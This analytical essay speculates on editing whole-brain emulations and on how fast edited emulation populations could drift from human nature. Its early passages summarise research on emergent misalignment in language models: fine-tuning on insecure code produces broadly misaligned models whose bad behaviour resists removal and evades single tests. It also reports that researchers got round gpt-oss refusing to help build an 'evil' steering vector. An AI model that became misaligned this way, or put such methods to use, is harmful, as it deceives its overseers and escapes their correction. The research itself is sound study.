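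Nadaf also tried three ways of removing the misalignment from the weights after training, and all failed. In one case the deleted pattern reappeared almost completely in the model's activity. Operators of an emulation should therefore expect to undo a bad edit by returning to a saved state, because removing it directly may not work.

The persona explanation is still disputed. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to fine-tuning wearing away the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some evidence for this, since models that behaved better at first deteriorated more. Wang and colleagues found evidence against it, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, since the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

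### Predicting the side effects

Emergent misalignment also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets and saw no clear relationship with size. They measured how much worse each model's behaviour became as a share of how much worse it could have become. The figure was 57 per cent for Ministral-3-14B and about 0.1 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. The usual fine-tuning method leaves one of the pathways in most of Qwen's layers untouched, which may explain why Qwen hardly changed. So testing one model would not have shown how another of similar size would respond.

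A single test can also miss the change. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. The eight models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, on average, to Betley's eight questions. Yet their discrimination score rose by 18 per cent of the gap between its starting value and the maximum. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 20 points on at least one kind of behaviour.

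Some precautions work without a theory. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps during fine-tuning and found that most of the intended skill usually came before the misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Operators could do the same with an emulation's saved states. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment in a damaged model by training it on 120 examples of secure code, but both teams knew what damage to look for.

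Partial understanding of a model helped researchers detect misalignment early. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5 per cent bad data, while their tests of behaviour still showed no misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that they could use a model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning to predict how well it would answer them afterwards.

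Language models can therefore be strongly edited with little understanding, but predicting the side effects takes more. Betley's team changed GPT-4o's character with 6,000 examples and a standard algorithm. Other teams worked for months to explain the change and still disagree about it. The delay does little harm if nobody has released the edited language model, but an emulated person could be living with the side effects in the meantime.

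### Reactivating memories in mice

The closest biological counterpart is a technique, described in *How Does the Sparse Memory “Engram” Neurons Encode the Memory*, for finding and reactivating the neurons that were active during an experience. Researchers use mice in which highly active neurons make a protein that can switch on the gene for a light-sensitive channel, unless the drug doxycycline prevents it. They stop giving the drug shortly before the mouse has an experience, so the neurons active during it acquire the channel. Later, blue light makes those neurons fire. If the experience was an electric shock, the light can make the mouse freeze in fear in a place unrelated to the shock.

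*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reviews how the field moved from reactivating memories to creating false ones. Ramirez's team had created a false memory in mice in 2013 by shocking them in one box while reactivating neurons that had been tagged when the mice were in another.

*A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* reports a similar experiment in a different part of the brain. Mice explored box A, where nothing bad happened, while the researchers tagged their active neurons. A day later the mice received a shock in box B while pulses of light reactivated the neurons tagged in A. Afterwards they froze more in box A than control mice. They froze no more than the controls in a neutral box C, so they had come to fear one particular place.

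The method can even reach memories that an animal can no longer recall. Mice normally forget what happened to them as infants. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* tagged neurons in 17-day-old mice as they explored a box, then reactivated those neurons during shocks when the mice were 63 days old. The mice came to fear the box.

To edit these memories, the researchers needed to know only which neurons had been active in the box, not how a brain represents a box. The mouse's own learning rules connected the box with the shock. A steering vector works similarly, because the researcher records activity in one condition and reproduces some of it in another.

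In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) recorded from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while they stimulated tagged neurons with light. The network responded with its own patterns, and did not simply replay the original activity or copy the pattern the light imposed. Both tagged and untagged neurons adjusted their firing, and the usual relationships between cells survived. This may explain why such a crude signal works.

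Researchers also have to find the right settings by trial and error. The tagged neurons for one memory are spread across many regions, according to *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, and different regions need different rates of stimulation. Twenty pulses a second work in one part of the hippocampus, while four work better in another part and in the prefrontal cortex. In a smell experiment described in *Illuminating odors*, light helped mice learn only if it pulsed 40 times a second and came at the same time as the odour.

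In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues created a memory in mice of an experience the mice had never had. They stimulated the part of a mouse's brain that responds to one smell while also stimulating pathways for reward or aversion. The mouse then sought or avoided that smell, though it had never encountered it. This required decoding, because the team had to know which cells represented the smell.

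Operators could use the tagging method much more precisely on an emulation, because they could log which neurons fired during any given second. The tagging window in a mouse lasts many hours and catches unrelated events. To make a copy trust its employer, they might record which neurons fired while it felt safe with an old friend, then reactivate them whenever it heard the company's name. Drug-like changes can't tie a feeling to a particular name. Tagging would still only give the copy a feeling about the name, and nobody has used it to give an animal anything as complicated as a belief that the company keeps its promises.

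### Steering an emulation

Steering would probably be easier to try on an emulation than fine-tuning. To make a copy more patient, operators could start many pairs of copies from one saved state, keep one copy in each pair calm, and make the other impatient. They would record how often each neuron fired, average the results for each group, and subtract the impatient average from the calm one. This would give about 86 billion numbers, one for each neuron, and they could then add a small electric current to each neuron in proportion to its number.

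A vector made from one copy would fit every other copy of the same person, because their neurons are numbered in the same way. An experiment on a language model suggests that a vector might still fit after some editing. When gpt-oss refused to produce the examples that Zeng and colleagues needed for an "evil" vector, they took the vector from a fine-tuned version that had complied, and it worked in the original. Two people's neurons do not match one to one, so operators would have to repeat the measurements to make a vector for each person.

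Brains also have no single layer where operators could add the push once and let later layers respond, because their neurons are connected in loops. The effects of a push would soon return to the cells that received it, and other cells would adjust, as they did in Jou's mice. As with a drug-like change, operators would have to find the right strength by testing copies.

### Fine-tuning an emulation

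Fine-tuning would be more powerful, but it depends on calculating how much each synapse contributed to an error, and spikes make this hard. In a simple model, a neuron fires when its input reaches a threshold. Raising the input from 50 to 60 per cent of the threshold doesn't change the output, so the output's calculated rate of change is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps. More realistic models have no perfect jump, but *Evolutionary algorithms as an alternative to backpropagation for supervised training* (2023) describes their spikes as almost discontinuous, with rates of change that can become very large. Engineers who train artificial spiking networks often replace the jump with a smooth slope when calculating these contributions.

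Researchers have already used the calculation to fit detailed models of single branching neurons. In *Efficient optimization of ODE neuron models using gradient descent*, Jones and Kording (2024) could recover the models' settings if they stimulated and recorded every part of the cell, but did less well with fewer recording sites. Operators of an emulation could record every part of every cell. *Gradient Diffusion* (2024) describes a way to add such calculations to existing brain-simulation software, including calculations for the rules by which cells regulate themselves and learn.

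A whole brain is a much larger problem. *Gradient Diffusion* describes a single-neuron simulation that used 200,000 steps for each simulated second. At that rate, tracing a mistake in a sentence back to a thought ten seconds earlier would take two million backward steps, whereas a language model's error passes through a few dozen layers for each word. Over millions of steps, the calculated rates tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Operators would also have to store or recompute the brain's state along the way, and each full copy takes petabytes.

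The trainers would also need a training signal. A language model can be corrected on each word of a good answer. A person's useful output is usually sparser, and it comes through muscle movements. If an emulation wrote a good report after a week's work, the trainers might have only one grade to train on, with no indication of which thoughts made the report good.

Operators could get a much richer training signal by using one copy to train another. They could record a copy concentrating well under a drug-like change, start an unedited copy from the same saved state, and give it the same task. They could then adjust the second copy's synapses until its neurons fired more like those of the first. Every neuron would have its own target every second, so nobody would need to trace errors back through the whole brain. As far as the published work shows, nobody has tried this, even on an emulated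 fly. The method could only spread a state that some copy had already reached, so it would not create a new ability.

Betley's team used about 6,000 examples. If each lasted one minute, that many would take 100 subjective hours to run. At the early prices given above, this would cost $800,000 to $4 million, plus the backward calculations, which could cost much more. The operators could run the examples in parallel batches, each from the same saved state.

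A brain might tolerate this kind of edit fairly well. Fine-tuning makes many small, coordinated changes to connection strengths, and Fournier's simulated circuits survived changes to their synapses better than changes within their neurons. But as with random changes, the copy's continued learning might gradually erase or reinforce the edit.

### One lifetime of examples

The largest difference between a language model and an emulation may be what each has learned from. Language models train on trillions of words by millions of people, including a great deal of fiction. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind emergent misalignment, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A person who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 440 million words in 40 years, less than a thousandth of a trillion. People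 also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, but all of that experience comes from one life.

This would probably limit fine-tuning and steering as it limits blind search, because such edits work best when they bring out something that is already there. An emulated tax lawyer has no latent skill in chemistry, so training it to do chemistry would mean teaching it the subject, at roughly the pace its learning rules allowed.

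The side effects of editing an emulation might also be less extreme, because the scanned person has only had practice at being one person. Training a copy to mislead customers would be less likely to bring out an exaggerated villain. But that person has also been angry, contemptuous and dishonest at times, and an edit that rewarded deception might strengthen whichever of those states made deception easiest. Operators who fine-tuned an emulation would need to test for the person's own worst behaviour, and their family might know more about that than a standard questionnaire would reveal.

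## How fast edited emulations could drift from human nature

Outside the computer it ran on, one edited copy would matter far less than what the whole population of emulations was like after years of copying, editing and competition. That population drifts when its abilities, motives and values move away from those of the people scanned, whatever the cause. People will disagree about how much emulations could change before they stopped being human, but they can still estimate how fast the change would happen.

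### The average, the edge and beyond

Emulations could diverge from today's humanity in three steps. Companies would first choose whom to scan, which could make the average emulation differ from the average person without altering anyone's mind. Operators could then edit the copies until some trait reached the edge of the human range. If they kept going, they would produce minds with no precedent. Choosing unusual people to scan sets the starting point for drift, though it isn't strictly drift itself.

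The range of human traits has no sharp edge. If a trait follows a bell curve, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above average and about one in a trillion is at least seven above, as Benson-Tilsen notes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. He wants people to be born seven standard deviations above average in problem-solving, and considers going further an unnecessary risk.

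An emulation could also leave the human range even if each of its traits, taken alone, stayed within it. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average on a given trait. If traits were independent, only about 20 people alive would be that extreme on three chosen traits at once. For five traits the odds would be one in 220 trillion, and far fewer people than that have ever lived. Real traits are correlated, which makes such combinations more likely, but operators who checked each trait separately could still fail to notice that they had made a new kind of person.

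### What choosing a thousand people would do

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He thinks the people they were copied from would be about as exceptional as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Under the selection formula given earlier, how far these people would be from average depends on how many candidates employers could consider and how well employers could judge them.

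| Candidates for 1,000 places | Average lead with perfect judgement | Average lead if *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 billion | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The leads are in standard deviations of productivity. About one person in 9,000 is at least 3.7 standard deviations above average, and the typical emulated worker would be that productive if employers could choose from everybody alive. The smaller pools are more realistic at first. Hanson expects early scans to destroy the brain, which would put most people off.

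Traits that correlate with productivity would shift too. If a trait had a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, a productivity lead of 3.7 standard deviations would shift the trait by about 0.7 standard deviations, putting the average emulation at about the 77th percentile of humans. Hanson predicts that emulations would tend to be married, religious, clever, persistent, extraverted, agreeable and calm, and would get up early. Each shift might be modest, but together they would make society noticeably different.

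Attitudes to copying and death could shift further, because they would directly affect who got copied. Hanson argued in 1994 that people reluctant to copy themselves would become a shrinking share of the population. People who made copies only for the pleasure of having them would multiply for a while but run out of money. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favor those whose habits brought their lineage the best long-term return, leaving little room for luxuries. He thought the wish for children would be the hardest value to change, but early emulations probably couldn't raise any, and children would be a poor investment compared with copying adults.

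Chance also matters if few people are scanned. Hanson thought that if emulation came late, when computing was already cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. If a thousand people were chosen without regard to a trait, their average on it would typically differ from the population's by about 0.03 standard deviations. For thirty people, the difference would typically be about 0.18, and more if one or two of them supplied most of the copies.

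None of this requires waiting for evolution. The population could change as fast as factories could supply computers to run the copies.

### Caplan's objection

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan argued on the economics website Econlib that Hanson doesn't take this selection seriously enough. Hanson often predicts what emulations would do from what people generally do, because emulations are copies of people. Yet he also says that only a tiny, hand-picked group would be copied. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve without complaint. If they did, he thinks, most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth.

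Caplan later told Hanson that the whole analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard academic theory answers this. According to Overcoming Bias, Caplan estimated that at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves. Hanson replied that the emulations' docility didn't matter much for most of the book. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he writes that he read the research on the economics of slavery and found no reason why all emulations would be slaves, let alone so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

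Caplan thought ordinary humans would do the choosing. He expected that most people wouldn't regard emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either, and ordinary humans would control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies woke up.

Caplan is right that the traits selected depend on who chooses. Owners picking servants would presumably favour docility, while investors lending money to emulations that ran their own affairs would favour ambition and prudence. Hanson's list of traits shows that he allows for selection, but he assumes something closer to the second arrangement. The shift would be similar in size either way, because the formula doesn't depend on which trait employers want. Selection could make Caplan's emulations 3.7 standard deviations more docile than average, though each would still be a copy of somebody who had lived.

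### Sixty years of foxes

The best-known experiment in changing a mind by selection, without understanding it, began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred only the tamest. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the method. Every month, testers offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and they scored its tameness at seven or eight months. By the 1990s the team was breeding from no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. They did not train the foxes, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

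In the sixth generation, a few pups began to whimper for attention and lick their handlers like dogs. These foxes, which the team called the "elite", made up 2 per cent of the tame foxes in that generation, according to Trut's later account with Lee Alan Dugatkin, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* (2017). Their share rose to 18 per cent by the tenth generation, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35. It was still about 70 per cent in 2017, after 58 generations.

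To check whether the foxes inherited this behaviour, the team transferred embryos between tame and aggressive mothers. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive vixen growled at her tame foster pups when they ran to greet people, and threw them back into the nest.

The percentage of elite foxes makes the change look faster than it was. If tameness follows a bell curve and a fox is elite when it scores above a fixed line, the average rose by about 2.7 standard deviations between the sixth generation and roughly the thirtieth, or about 0.1 per generation.

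Breeders would have predicted a faster change. They estimate the gain per generation by multiplying how far the chosen parents' average is above the population's by the share of the variation that is genetic. Trut's team put that share at about 35 per cent for the foxes' reactions to people. Parents chosen as strictly as in the 1990s would be about 1.75 standard deviations above average, giving a gain of 0.6 standard deviations per generation. The real gain was about a sixth of that. The team may have been less strict in earlier years, and it brought in outside farm foxes to avoid inbreeding, which would have diluted the tameness. The useful variation may also have started to run out.

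Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, conclude that Belyaev's foxes changed quickly because he was concentrating variation they already had. Breeders in eastern Canada had kept the foxes' ancestors in captivity since the late 1800s, though popular accounts often say that Belyaev tamed wild foxes. Photographs from Canadian farms show unusually friendly animals, and in 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Genetic tests on 24 of the experiment's foxes traced all their maternal lines to Canada. Belyaev also favoured exceptionally calm foxes when choosing founders. When he tried wild river otters, few would breed in captivity, and he gave up.

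The fox experiment is therefore good evidence about choosing whom to copy and pushing a trait towards the edge of its existing range. New mutations probably contributed little to the result, so it is weak evidence about pushing a trait beyond that range. People already vary as the foxes did, and employers could use that variation as soon as they could scan the right people.

The foxes also provide evidence on whether selecting for one trait changes others. Trut reports patchy coats, floppy ears and curled tails from about the eighth generation, and Belyaev believed that selecting for tameness had produced them. Lord and colleagues reply that patchy coats and floppy ears were already present on the Canadian farms. Curled tails appeared in 9 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the others, but nobody had checked whether the tamest foxes were more likely to have them. In such small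 populations, chance could also explain a large difference. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of Lord and colleagues' points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for a domestication trait are too strict.

The changes in the pups' development are better established. Ordinary farm foxes begin to show fear at about six weeks, and the tame ones at nine weeks or later. The tamer the line, the later its stress hormones surged. Selecting emulations for calmness might likewise change how they respond to real danger, though an emulation of an adult would not go through a childhood in which the change could build up.

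### Two clocks

The fox team bred about one generation a year. An emulation could go through its tests much faster, and how much faster depends on how fast it runs.

| Subjective time | Calendar time at 5 times human speed | Calendar time at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour working week | 8 hours | 2.4 minutes |
| A year | 73 days | 9 hours |
| A century | 20 years | 5 weeks |

Early emulations would run at no more than five times human speed, according to the sceptical 2026 essay, while Hanson thinks 1,000 times would eventually be typical. At 1,000 times human speed, operators could run 58 rounds of selection in three weeks, with a subjective year of testing in each round.

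Hanson expects the emulation economy to double every few weeks and the whole era to last a year or two before something else replaces it. Emulations running at this speed would experience 1,000 to 2,000 years in that time, so a trend too slow for one person to notice in a lifetime could change human nature a great deal.

If the economy doubled every month, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would still wait about 83 subjective years for each doubling, several times as long as people wait today. Its surroundings would seem nearly stagnant, and nobody could double the number of emulations quickly by its standards. But a new variant could spread without population growth, because an owner could stop the copies of one version and start another on the same computers within minutes.

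Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per calendar year would be around 40 per cent. His figures imply about 100 generations a year, one for every ten subjective years.

The same arithmetic applies to values. Suppose each generation differed from the last by 0.01 standard deviations in how much it cared about honesty. If every change went the same way, the total after 100 generations would be one standard deviation. If the changes went in random directions, most would cancel out and the typical total would be 0.1 standard deviations. So subjective time wouldn't matter much unless something kept pushing values in one direction.

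Caplan finds Shakespeare's characters and the ancient Roman historians as easy to understand as modern ones, and thinks human nature is largely constant. Hanson thinks our ancestors were stranger than historical fiction makes them seem, though in *Caplan on Age of Em* he calls this a tiny point that little else in his book depends on. If Caplan is right, two thousand years of ordinary life barely changed how people think and feel, and two thousand subjective years might change emulations no more than that without selection or editing.

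Caplan also doubts that the era would be short. He expects zoning, scarce resources and slow human workers to hold the economy back, and he'd be amazed if emulations even doubled its annual growth rate. Slower growth would probably delay the cheap, fast hardware that drift on this scale requires. But once the hardware existed, an era of 20 calendar years instead of two would allow ten times as much subjective time for drift.

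Running emulations faster would also shorten the time they remained poorly understood. Anna Salamon, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar calculation about safety research in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. She suggested that a project four years ahead of its rivals would have about 4,000 years of thinking time at 1,000 times human speed. Emulations studying their own brains would gain the same extra time. Salamon thought they could improve themselves by altering their brains, but warned, without estimating a rate, that once this started "the brains can become inhuman fast".

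### What competition would push them to do

Selection pushes drift in a particular direction, and competition could make that selection hard to avoid. Shulman describes a market in which pay barely covers the cost of hardware. Any real gain in productivity would let a group of emulations expand enormously, and a group that fell behind might be unable to pay for its computers. Competitors might therefore have to adopt an edit that raised output even if it also raised the risk of insanity or changed values.

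A small edit would be enough, because the best clan in Hanson's labour market would be only a few per cent ahead of its closest rival. A clan that refused the edit might survive on lower pay for a while, but its share of the population would shrink.

Shulman doubts that one country's laws would stop this. If two economies start at the same size, and the one that allows risky edits doubles every four weeks while the one that forbids them doubles every five, the first would be about six times as large after a year. The country with the ban might drop it before then, or lose the power to keep it.

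*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers where unchecked selection could lead. In one scenario, emulations spend all their time on repetitive work, because the capacity for humour, love, art and play no longer helps anyone earn a living. In another, companies learn to separate the brain's modules and sell their services. An emulation then rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself, and goes on to rent its language skills and finally its decisions. The most efficient arrangement might be a network of modules in which nobody is conscious, though the society could still be rich and technologically advanced.

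Bostrom takes this seriously because people don't currently maximise their reproduction. Couples choose to have fewer children than they could support, and children take many years to grow up, so wealth has been able to grow faster than population. Emulations could copy themselves at once and wouldn't need to raise the copies. Any group that cared only about multiplying could therefore quickly outnumber the others, even if it started as a tiny minority.

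He also considers whether play and art might survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. He doubts it, because such displays in nature often serve to attract mates, and emulations wouldn't reproduce sexually. They could also hire an auditor to certify their abilities, which would take fewer resources than writing poetry.

Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, and they require different amounts of understanding. Renting out modules requires finding them and connecting them to other minds, which is impossible while emulations remain opaque. Removing consciousness would be just as hard. When a reader of Caplan's review proposed removing self-awareness but keeping the intellect, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain whose removal would do that and leave the rest working.

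A life of nothing but work needs only selection and crude edits, so it could come much earlier. How far it went would depend on whether rest and friendship are useless to a worker. Hanson thinks they are often useful, and his list of productive people includes many married, religious and agreeable ones. Bostrom's argument is stronger for pleasures that don't help anyone work, and in Hanson's own 1994 account, emulations give up most of those.

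### What could slow it down

The simplest way to limit drift is to restore a saved state. Shulman imagines police and officials who work for a short time and are then replaced by fresh copies of the same state, so that their views never change. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed and reset every subjective morning could work 365,000 days in a calendar year without accumulating any experience. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy every five subjective minutes, so there would be many states to restore.

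Restarting a copy erases what it has learned. Hanson pointed out to one of Caplan's readers that in many jobs workers gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A copy restored from a state saved 1,000 subjective years earlier would know nothing about its colleagues or their methods, and teaching it would bring back some of the drift that the restart had removed. Employers would probably use daily restarts for routine work and accept some drift elsewhere.

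Restarts would also make risky edits more attractive. If an edit drove workers mad after a subjective year, an employer who ran no copy for more than a day would lose little. Restarting stops a mind from changing through experience, but it also preserves any edits already made. Shulman warns that a government could use restarts to make a tyranny permanent as well as to protect a liberal constitution.

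Ageing would also limit drift, since Hanson expects emulations to retire after a few subjective centuries. In 1994 he suggested that very old emulations might go mad. An era of 1,000 to 2,000 subjective years would then contain only a handful of successive careers for each clan, each starting from a younger saved state. People don't live long enough to test this prediction, but if it holds, no single mind would keep changing for the whole era.

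Hanson also argued that employers wouldn't need crude edits, because existing people are varied enough. The figures support him at first, since choosing well from a million volunteers gives a lead of 2.4 standard deviations without harming anyone's mind, while a round of blind editing might add 0.45 at best. But employers can use this variation only once, and would then have to turn to training or edits.

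If the gains from editing shrank by a fifth each round, they would add a total of about 2.3 standard deviations, as calculated earlier. Starting from 3.7, that would bring a trait to about 6, roughly the edge of the human range. This assumes that the edits do no harm and work as well on exceptional people as on average ones, and both assumptions are doubtful. So blind editing might raise ability to the edge of the human range but have difficulty raising it further. Motives could shift further, since blind edits should change them more easily.

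Bostrom asks whether emulations could agree among themselves to limit selection. Checking each copy against the original would prevent copying errors, but copies would still change as they learned, matured and enhanced themselves. The original population would also include some people happy to give up leisure to multiply faster. He therefore prefers to change the incentives, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising minds that still enjoy themselves.

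A single country that did this would be at a disadvantage, so Bostrom thinks it would work only under a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code that enforced itself. He notes that the long run "may actually be quite short" for emulations. Groups that expected to be overtaken might also give up their leisure before the competition began.

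### Copies that start out different

An emulation might differ from the scanned person before anyone edited it, because machine learning would fill in whatever the measurements had missed. Recordings of living human brains will be scarce, so Zanichelli and colleagues suggest training models on data from smaller animals to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure.

Critics of emulation research argue that training a simulated brain could make it less human. A trainer can easily measure whether the simulated brain works, but it is much harder to measure whether it works as the original person's brain did. Training would therefore tend to find settings that work, and there may be many of those for each one that matches the original. Language models, for example, learned to write as people do without acquiring the same mechanisms. An emulation with substitute learning rules might act exactly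 like the scanned person for half a minute and then gradually stop resembling them.

Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation carries a much higher risk of distorted values than other ways of raising intelligence, such as editing genes, because builders would copy what they could and then fill in the details by seeing what worked. In an ordinary child, growing up among other people fills in those details. The gaps would probably be largest in the value-laden structures beneath the cortex, where mistakes would matter most.

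Turaga's models of the fly's visual system are evidence that filling gaps by training can work, because training them to see made their activity match that of living flies. But the purpose of a visual system is well known, and the trainers set the models much the same task that a fly's eyes evolved to do. Nobody could write down an equally good test for affection or a sense of fairness. Training that rewarded useful work would probably replace them with something useful.

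This kind of drift would need only time, not competition or further edits. Testing for it would be quick with very fast emulations, since at 1,000 times human speed a copy would live through a decade in under four days. At five times human speed the same test would take two years and, at the early prices given above, cost between $700 million and $3.5 billion. The first emulations would probably have the most gaps and be the hardest to test for slow change.

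Testers would also need to know how much change is normal, because people's values shift over ten years of ordinary life. The best comparison would be the scanned person, after the same decade outside the computer, but that person would be dead if Hanson is right about the first scans.
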